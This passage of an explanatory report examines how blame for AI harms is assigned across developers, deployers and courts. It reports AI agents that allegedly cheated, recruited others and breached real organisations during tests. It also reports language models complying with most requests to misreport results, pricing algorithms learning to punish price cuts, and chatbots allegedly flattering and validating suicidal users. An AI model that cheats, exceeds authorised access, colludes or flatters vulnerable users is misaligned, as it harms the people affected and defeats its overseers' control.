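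Other readers think that an explanation based on alarms and procedures is too ordinary for what happened. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A good alarm would have stopped this attack, but the next model might still have learned to cheat and to recruit others.

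These two readings are compatible. Stopping the run on 27 June might well have prevented the breach, and so might a model that reported that the task was impossible and gave up. The emphasis still matters because a company that treats the incident as a security failure will mostly spend on better security. OpenAI's plan addresses both, with stricter isolation and monitoring as well as changes to training.

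One commenter on a copy of the outside report posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of an official accident board. The complaint about the terms is fair, but without the visit the public would have had only OpenAI's version of the motive.

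### Do developers prefer causes they can fix?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similar incident in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real company. It is nearly a full explanation if the model had good reason to think the target was part of the exercise. But if the model's reasoning shows that it recognised a real company and carried on, there is also a problem with the model.

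In four of the five accounts from 2025, developers placed the cause outside the model, which fits the suspicion that they prefer such causes. OpenAI, the exception, blamed training in 2025 and again in 2026. Both times it had already withdrawn the model, so the admission did not require it to stop selling anything. In all of these accounts, the developer named a cause it could say it had fixed or was fixing.

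That pattern could arise without any dishonesty. A firm can write a good postmortem only after it finds the cause, and prompts, permissions and bugs are easier to trace than the effects of training. They also tend to cause sudden failures that users notice, whereas a trained tendency may appear in one task out of thousands.

Published postmortems are a selected sample. xAI and Replit wrote about failures that users had already posted online, and OpenAI wrote about the Hugging Face incident after the victim had gone public. Incidents rarely lead to a public account if nobody noticed them, the firm settled them quietly with one customer, or the firm never found the cause. A handful of famous cases therefore cannot show how often training is to blame. Estimating that would require comparing what a developer published with its complete internal list of incidents, including the unsolved ones.

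## When do organisations blame the algorithm, and does it work?

Developers write most postmortems, but the people an AI system harms usually deal with the deployer. A deployer can blame the software, its own staff or the person who complains. Courts and official inquiries have examined several such explanations, mostly for systems much simpler than today's AI agents.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's rules didn't allow that, and the airline refused the refund.

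Business Law Today reports that Air Canada at first admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. The airline argued there that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

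Air Canada did not explain why it should escape liability, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, had to supply an argument for it before rejecting it. As the law firm Lerners quotes him, he wrote that the airline suggested "in effect" that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called this "a remarkable submission". Lawyers often describe the case without that qualification, saying that the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity.

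Moffatt won because Air Canada owed him a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline had to pay him C$650.88 in damages. Rivers did not need to know why the chatbot was wrong or whether an outside vendor had built it.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, calls the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The ruling does not bind other courts, but ordinary negligence law was enough to defeat Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot, without a special statute like California's AB 316.

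### England's exam grades

The British government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Except for small groups, Ofqual then replaced the teachers' grades with grades from a statistical model. The model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's results in previous years, and these were given out in rank order. A brilliant pupil could therefore miss a top grade because her school had no recent ones.

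The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Protesters in London chanted obscenities about the algorithm, and within four days the government restored the teachers' grades wherever they were higher. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

The model had done roughly what Williamson asked for. Teachers had been generous, and accepting their grades raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to about 38%. The model could prevent that rise only by lowering many individual grades on thin evidence. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept this. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), likewise concluded that it would have been extremely difficult for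 any grading model to win public confidence.

No court ruled on the model. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and Johnson removed the education department's most senior civil servant. Williamson, who had set the model's aim, kept his post for another year. Blaming the algorithm did not calm the public, but it may have helped shift the consequences from the minister to officials.

### Dutch childcare benefits

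Over more than a decade, ending in 2019, Dutch tax officials wrongly blamed tens of thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error in the paperwork. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and an official checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why an application had scored high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax administration had discriminated by using applicants' nationality as a sign of risk.

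*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, criticised ministers, officials, parliament for passing harsh laws, and judges for upholding the all-or-nothing repayments for years. It spread responsibility much more widely than people outside the Netherlands do when they call this an algorithm scandal, as they often do. The model influenced whom officials checked, but the repayment rule caused much of the financial damage. A model that ignored nationality would still have sent parents into the same process, though probably a different mix of them. Amnesty also describes an incentive to reclaim money, since the anti-fraud operation had to recover enough to cover its own costs.

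The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The data protection regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million, so the money moved from one part of the state to another. The government also promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, has argued that its software decided nothing, which is almost the reverse of Air Canada's argument. Patients and their families are suing the company and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that the defendants used the tool to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. UnitedHealth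 says nH Predict is a guide and that coverage decisions follow medical criteria.

UnitedHealth can hardly blame the algorithm for denying coverage, because doing so would come close to admitting that it breached its own policies. In February 2025 a judge let some of the claims against the insurer proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Becker's Payer's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that those claims depend on whether the insurer honoured terms stating that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage.

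The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. If that is true, a doctor could sign every refusal while the software in effect determined how long patients stayed. The plaintiffs also allege an error rate above 90%, based on the refusals that patients overturned on appeal. That figure is much weaker evidence, because by the plaintiffs' own account about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases.

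UnitedHealth asked the court to begin with the narrow question of whether the tool had replaced physicians for the named patients. The court refused in September 2025. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs now also say that customers overpaid for their plans given the company's misconduct, and want part of the premiums back. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new argument, the filed-rate defence, which generally stops courts from revising prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company could have raised it months earlier. No court has decided whether the tool replaced doctors, and UnitedHealth has paid no damages.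 The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the parties until April 2027 to finish work with trial experts, and the court has since pushed back other deadlines.

### Horizon and the subpostmasters

The British Post Office defended its software for years and blamed the people who used it. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied, sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, who ran the branches, make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them. About 1,000 people were convicted between roughly 2000 and 2013, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*.

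A deployer usually gains by calling the product faulty, but the Post Office had based prosecutions and debt claims on Horizon's figures, and admitting a fault would have put all of them in doubt. Fujitsu, the supplier, had a large contract and a reputation to protect. Both therefore gained from denying that Horizon was at fault, and neither had much reason to expose weaknesses in the other's account. The blame fell on people who could not inspect the system, as it sometimes has on drivers and pilots.

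BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu prosecuted nobody but controlled technical evidence on which the prosecutions depended. Its engineer Gareth Jenkins gave expert evidence for the Post Office, including at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison while pregnant. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had fatally undermined his credibility as an expert by failing to disclose bugs he knew about. The convicted subpostmasters did not learn of that advice until 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

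A legal presumption made computer evidence harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster who said a shortfall was false therefore needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records. In 2025 the government asked for views on changing the rule.

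The defence of Horizon failed in the High Court in 2019, after 555 subpostmasters brought a joint civil claim. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which undermined the assumption that only the subpostmaster could have caused a discrepancy. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law clearing most of the remaining subpostmasters in 2024.

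The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make such errors, yet for practical purposes the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that later volumes will show "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions (quoted in TechMarketView, 2025). Those volumes were still unpublished at the end of November 2026, so the inquiry has yet to set out fully what each organisation did wrong. It cannot rule on civil or criminal liability.

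So far, the public has paid most of the cost. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts compensation at about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. Fujitsu (2025) apologised and said it was discussing a contribution with the government. Eleven months later, MPs were still urging it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. A clearer finding on Fujitsu's share of the blame could raise its contribution beyond hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that police are preparing files on 15 suspects for prosecutors.

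### Cheating through vague goals

In each of the exam, benefits and insurance cases, somebody set a goal for the system or the staff around it. Developers who favour the incentive explanation would like to generalise from such cases. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people give goals to machines and how machines respond.

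In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How people reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
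| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The potential gain was the same throughout, at most 60 cents for ten sixes. A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate and found much the same pattern among those who did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial lets people profit from a lie without stating it explicitly.

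This supports part of the incentive explanation. A manager who tells an agent to maximise profit may be asking for dishonesty in a way that is easy to deny later, so neutral wording does not prove an innocent aim. But the developer or integrator usually designs the controls customers use to set goals, so a vendor that sells a setting for prioritising profit and then blames customers for using it is leaving out its own contribution.

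In the dial experiments, a simple program raised the reported numbers as far as the setting required, so the results do not show that a language model will invent a dishonest method. To test language models, the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for the same task in ordinary language. They gave these instructions to models and to 975 human agents, who earned more if they complied. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%.

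Human agents were much less likely than the models to carry out requests for full cheating. They carried out about 25% to 40% of these requests across the die-roll task and a similar task about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task. When the instructions in the die-roll task asked for honesty, both humans and models overwhelmingly complied.

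In these experiments, honest instructions prevented most of the cheating, and using a human agent instead of the model often did too. Both the request and the agent mattered, so the model can still be at fault even if the cheating would not have happened without the customer's goal. A developer that says a human clerk would have done no better under the same target should have to show it.

Both sides could also use the results on safeguards. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still cheated in most cases after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The only message that changed this was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A developer can blame the deployer for omitting such a ban, since the deployer knows its own tasks and is well placed to write one. The deployer can reply that nobody should have to forbid every kind of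 cheating in advance.

The experiments did not test a case like the complaints desk. The compliance figures come from instructions whose writers said they wanted full cheating, while the energy supplier may have wanted only quick replies. Newer models have also replaced the four in the study. A more useful test for that dispute would give current models and human clerks the same 95% target, with no hint that cheating was welcome.

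In another study, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. If companies buy AI products the same way, a developer that trains its agent to refuse dishonest requests will lose some sales.

### Less outrage, but not always less liability

*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. The participants were online recruits, a roughly representative sample and a group of technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This was mainly because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decision. Companies also got less credit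 when an algorithm made hiring fairer.

These results may not apply to every kind of misconduct. Motive matters a great deal when people judge discrimination, but probably less when a chatbot gives bad advice about a refund. People may also react differently to a company that openly uses its algorithm as an excuse.

The best evidence that an algorithm reduces public blame comes from biased decisions in which people see little human prejudice. A grading algorithm gave the British government little protection in 2020, when thousands of pupils received disappointing grades on the same morning and knew who had ordered the system. Famous cases probably overstate how often blaming the algorithm fails, because an organisation that deflects blame successfully is less likely to face an inquiry.

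In court, blaming the system fails when liability depends on what the organisation did or promised. Moffatt had to show carelessness and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs have to show a broken contract, neither of which requires proof of a motive. The excuse is more likely to work when the claimant must prove intent, as Mobley had to for the intentional discrimination claims he lost against Workday. Juries may also be more lenient than the legal rules suggest. In many American cases they decide each party's percentage of fault, and if they react as Bigman's participants did, a company that let an algorithm decide could pay less than one whose manager made the same decision.

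## Who answers for pricing software, the vendor or its customers?

Plaintiffs often sue a vendor of pricing software together with competing landlords or hotels, and accuse them of using the software to charge more than competition would allow. Vendors argue that people set the prices and the software only advises them, and their customers usually say the same. UnitedHealth makes a similar argument about nH Predict.

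Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, bans agreements that restrain trade. Competitors that each decide alone to charge high prices do not break it, so the vendor and its customers share the defence that there was no agreement. They also gain little from arguing over percentages of fault, because under federal antitrust law each conspirator can owe three times the whole loss and cannot recover a share from the others. A defendant that fears losing does better to settle early, and the government may ask it to help with the case against the remaining defendants.

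### Three ways for software to raise prices

Suppose two landlords on the same street each have 20 empty flats at $2,000 a month. Either could fill them by asking $1,900, and each fears that the other will do so first, which keeps rents down.

Software can weaken that fear by pooling confidential data. If both landlords enter their vacancies and the rents on their signed leases, and the vendor uses each one's figures to advise the other, the advice reflects whether the neighbour is cutting rents. The vendor is the more obvious one to blame because it built the system, but landlords who knew how it worked and kept supplying data share the blame.

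Giving competing landlords the same recommendation can have the same effect, even if the program uses only public data. If it recommends $2,100 to both landlords, and each expects the other to comply, neither needs to undercut the other. Responsibility then falls more heavily on the customers, because the recommendation raises rents only if they follow it. A vendor that presses them to accept it takes on some of the blame.

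The landlords could also use separate programs that learn by trial and error. Each program might learn that when it cuts rent, the others do too, and so stop cutting. Rents would then stay high because of how the programs learn and because the owners told them to maximise profit. Since nobody agreed to anything or shared any data, there may be no one to hold responsible under antitrust law.

### RealPage and its landlords

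The largest dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024. Common Dreams quotes the department's claim that competing landlords agreed to share non-public rents and lease terms, which RealPage used to train and run its software. The complaint also accused RealPage of monopolisation, according to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. That charge concerns only the vendor. RealPage calls its data "aggregated and anonymized", according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. It said in a 2024 public statement that landlords never have to follow its recommendations and accept them at widely varying rates.

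RealPage and the department announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public information to determine rents and stop training its models on active leases, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). It would pay no financial penalty. The terms would last seven years, or four if the department decides they are no longer needed, Mondaq reports.

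RealPage also agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor and, according to the Justice Department, to cooperate in the government's case against property managers that had used its software. Three months earlier, Greystar, the largest US landlord, had promised to help the government pursue its monopolisation claims against RealPage. Getting each side to cooperate against the other is a good way to obtain evidence that both would rather withhold, but a firm that has just settled has its own reasons to describe the other side as the instigator.

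The settlement deals mainly with pooled data. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called it a sham because "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" He has a point, since software can give competitors common recommendations without using secret data. The department partly addressed such recommendations by requiring RealPage to remove or redesign features that limit price cuts or align competitors' prices.

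Most of the money has come from landlords. In a separate class action in Tennessee, 41 of them agreed to pay renters $359.9 million, and the court gave final approval on 15 October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. A third goes to lawyers' fees. Greystar's share was $50 million, and it paid $7 million more in another settlement, Rico (2025) reports. CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M*, which covers the second round of these deals, reports that the landlords also agreed to withdraw non-public data from RealPage's databases and stop relying on its software to set rents.

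The formula for dividing the settlement fund uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, or roughly $40 to $260 a month on a $2,000 rent. The landlords deny wrongdoing. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, says that the court "has not decided who is right or wrong".

RealPage remains a defendant in that case. In October 2026 the judge refused to let state attorneys general join talks on a possible further settlement, but said he would consider their objections, according to *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026). Several states have gone to a federal appeals court because the private settlements could stop them from seeking damages, and 25 other states back them, according to *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims* (Perlman, 2026).

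The governments' cases also continue. In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with another property manager, Willow Bridge, which it accuses of sharing data through RealPage and agreeing to align rents, according to McConnell, Pandya and colleagues in *DOJ's Proposed Settlement with Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial against RealPage and several landlords, Monterose (2026) reports in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

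### The same software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Cendyn sells Rainmaker, a program that recommends room rates to casino-hotels. Hotel guests sued over it in Las Vegas and Atlantic City. They lost their appeal in the Las Vegas case but won in the Atlantic City case.

In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests first alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Such a claim also requires proof of a "rim", an agreement among the customers. The guests dropped that claim on appeal and argued instead that the separate licences together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in August 2025. It reasoned that a hotel might often accept recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient, and that a licence to receive advice does not restrain the hotel's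 pricing. The full court declined to rehear the case in December, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*.

The Atlantic City hotels similarly argued that businesses may separately choose the same service. A trial judge accepted this defence in 2024, partly because the hotels had adopted the program over 14 years and kept the final say on prices. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, revived the case. The guests allege that each hotel supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy, that Rainmaker used them to advise the others, and that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations. Room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell, which is odd for casinos because empty rooms also mean fewer gamblers.

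The hotels pointed out that they could override any price. But *Leaving Las Vegas* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes allegations that they were supposed to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that the software company scored each hotel on how often it did. The court thought that these limits and the scoring, together with the 90% figure, supported an inference of agreement. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the court also held that prices are fixed once competitors agree on them, even if someone later departs from them.

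Arnold & Porter considers the two rulings largely reconcilable, because the Las Vegas guests had not alleged that Rainmaker used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might take up. Arnold & Porter's reading seems better. Holland & Knight (2026) finds an emerging consensus among courts that claims can survive if plaintiffs allege pooled confidential data and fail if they do not. But the courts have so far ruled only on what each set of guests chose to allege, not on whether Rainmaker used data this way. The Atlantic City plaintiffs did not have to explain a program they had never seen, but they still have to prove their claims.

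An acceptance rate of 90% is ambiguous. Hotels might accept the recommendations because the advice is good, because overriding it is a nuisance, or because they expect their competitors to accept too. It would help to know how often hotels tried to charge less than the recommended price, and what happened when they did. If they could freely charge more than the recommended price but got a phone call from the vendor whenever they charged less, the vendor could hardly claim that it only gave advice.

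### What Yardi's source code settled

Yardi sells rent-setting software called Revenue IQ. In *Mach v. Yardi*, California renters alleged a "give to get" deal in which landlords gave Yardi their confidential rents, knowing that it would use them to advise competitors. Both sides agreed to look first at whether the software used one customer's data in its recommendations to another, and Yardi gave the renters its source code.

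Judge Michael Markman ruled for Yardi and the landlords without a trial, finding that the code of Yardi's pricing software did not show a deal among landlords to share data. His order is attached to Alameda County Superior Court's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). Customers typically chose three to five comparison properties themselves. Yardi got rents for these comparisons by having people phone landlords and pose as renters, which Markman called the opposite of landlords agreeing to share. One rule did use nationwide trends, including prices, to predict how many flats a landlord would have free in 30 days, but he saw no evidence of a deal in that either. Yardi (2025) called the ruling a "complete victory on the merits".

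By then the renters had changed their theory. They argued that the landlords had accepted an invitation to use one program to beat the market, whatever data went into it. Markman replied that sharing a supplier is legal and that the renters had no evidence of an agreement among landlords. That may well be right, but the first phase of evidence-gathering had been about the software. The source code was excellent evidence on pooled data, but it was nearly useless on the new theory because it could not show what landlords promised one another or what a vendor's sales staff told them.

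A federal case in Washington state, *Duffy v. Yardi*, may go further into that second question. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik let renters proceed on a claim that the alleged conspiracy was illegal per se, so they would not have to prove its effect on the market. The Tennessee judge in the RealPage case had set plaintiffs the harder task of proving harm to competition, partly because he saw customers as free to refuse the software's prices. Nobody had alleged that RealPage or the landlords "can enforce acceptance of price recommendations". Lasnik expressly disagreed with him, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

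Yardi answered that Lasnik could consider only the renters' allegations at that stage. *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the renters opposed Yardi's request for a ruling without trial and asked for more information on how its employees allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents. Later that month Lasnik dismissed several out-of-state property managers from the case because his court lacked jurisdiction over them, Multifamily Dive reports. Yardi and the defendants with ties to Washington state stayed in the case.

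### High prices without an agreement

The casino and rent cases all involve a shared vendor. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether separate programs could reach high prices on their own. They simulated two sellers, each with a simple learning algorithm that chose among 15 prices, saw both sellers' last prices and profited or lost accordingly. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and scored the results with a profit index:

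Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the sellers' average profit, π_N is their profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is what they would earn by acting as a single monopolist. The index was about 85% in the main setting. If each seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, an index of 85% would mean each earned about $185. The index fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

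The algorithms had learned to retaliate against price cuts. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over the next few rounds. The sellers' goal and the learning method were enough to produce this behavior, without a vendor pooling the sellers' data or any seller agreeing to follow another. However, the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, in a market where demand never changed, and few hotels would wait that long.

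Language models are already extensively trained before they set any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market and tested two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first warned them not to undermine profitability, while the second reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions but were clearly higher under the first. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars.

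A vendor could say that its customer's wording raised the price, and the customer could answer that prices were too high even with the gentler wording. Both would be right, but the customer would have the better excuse because few managers would guess that an instruction to protect profits could have this effect. GPT-4 is an old model, so a dispute today would require repeating the test on the model the customer used.

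The evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Because stations that adopt software may differ from those that do not, they used how widely a station's brand had adopted it to predict whether that station had.

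*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper, found that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' average margins by about 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. The software was therefore probably not just better at predicting demand, since that would have helped stations without rivals too. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did. Margins took about a year to start rising, which fits with the programs learning. The version published in 2024 found the same pattern and extended it to markets with three stations.

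But Assad and colleagues could not see the software, and the price data don't show whether two stations that adopted used the same vendor's program or separate ones. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about whom to blame, though it is good evidence that something about *joint* adoption softened competition.

### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence prices. It bars vendors from distributing such an algorithm, and customers from using one, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bars anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. Vendors seem more likely than customers to break this second rule, and courts will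 have to decide whether scoring customers on their overrides amounts to coercion. The law makes complaints easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

New York's law covers only housing and took effect in December 2025. It gives vendors and landlords separate duties. A vendor may not knowingly or recklessly help landlords avoid competition through software that collects information from two or more of them, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such software's recommendations. Training an algorithm on the information counts as processing it, and the ban applies whether or not the information is confidential. RealPage sued on free-speech grounds, and its motion to block enforcement was pending when Patterson Belknap published *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic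 Pricing* in January 2026.

A landlord in New York can defend itself by saying that it did not know how the software worked. This gives vendors a reason to explain their products clearly in the contract, so that customers cannot claim ignorance, and gives customers a reason not to ask. Two landlords that each wrote their own learning program would face less legal risk. Even if both programs settled on $2,100, as Calvano's simulated sellers might, the landlords would not be using a common algorithm as California defines it, and no vendor would be collecting data from both of them, as New York's definition requires.

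## What do lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths dispute?

RealPage and its landlords can blame each other, but a company that runs a consumer chatbot usually has no business customer to blame. It trains the model, writes its instructions, sets the safeguards and offers the product directly to the public. When a user dies and the family sues, the dispute is over whether the product's design or the user's own condition or conduct caused the death.

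As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. The families' accounts remain allegations, even when their lawyers quote real conversations.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become dependent on the app and that its characters drew him into romantic and sexual conversations. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed both founders before they started the company and had since rehired them.

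The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so the ruling is not evidence of what happened. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. Judge Anne Conway held that the app is a product for claims that arise from its defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output is protected speech.

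The distinction between expression and design affects how families describe the cause. A claim that a character said something terrible may fail as a complaint about expression, while a claim that the company left out age checks or programmed its characters with human mannerisms concerns design. The line is hard to draw for a language model because training is a large part of its design and mainly affects which words it produces.

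Google, also a defendant in *Garcia*, said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway ruled that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google".

The companies never had to answer the question of cause at trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all of them, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The only outside diagnosis that Conway's order mentions came from Sewell's therapist, who, according to Garcia, blamed social media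 because they did not know about the app.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became Adam's closest confidant. They say it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and encouraged him to hide his feelings from his family.

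The Raines argue that the product worked as OpenAI designed it to. They point to GPT-4o's memory, human-like warmth, tendency to prolong conversations and the flattery that OpenAI later admitted in its postmortem. They also cite changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behavior. Until May 2024, they say, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The new rules required it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care.

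The family attributes these choices to OpenAI's commercial incentives. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week.

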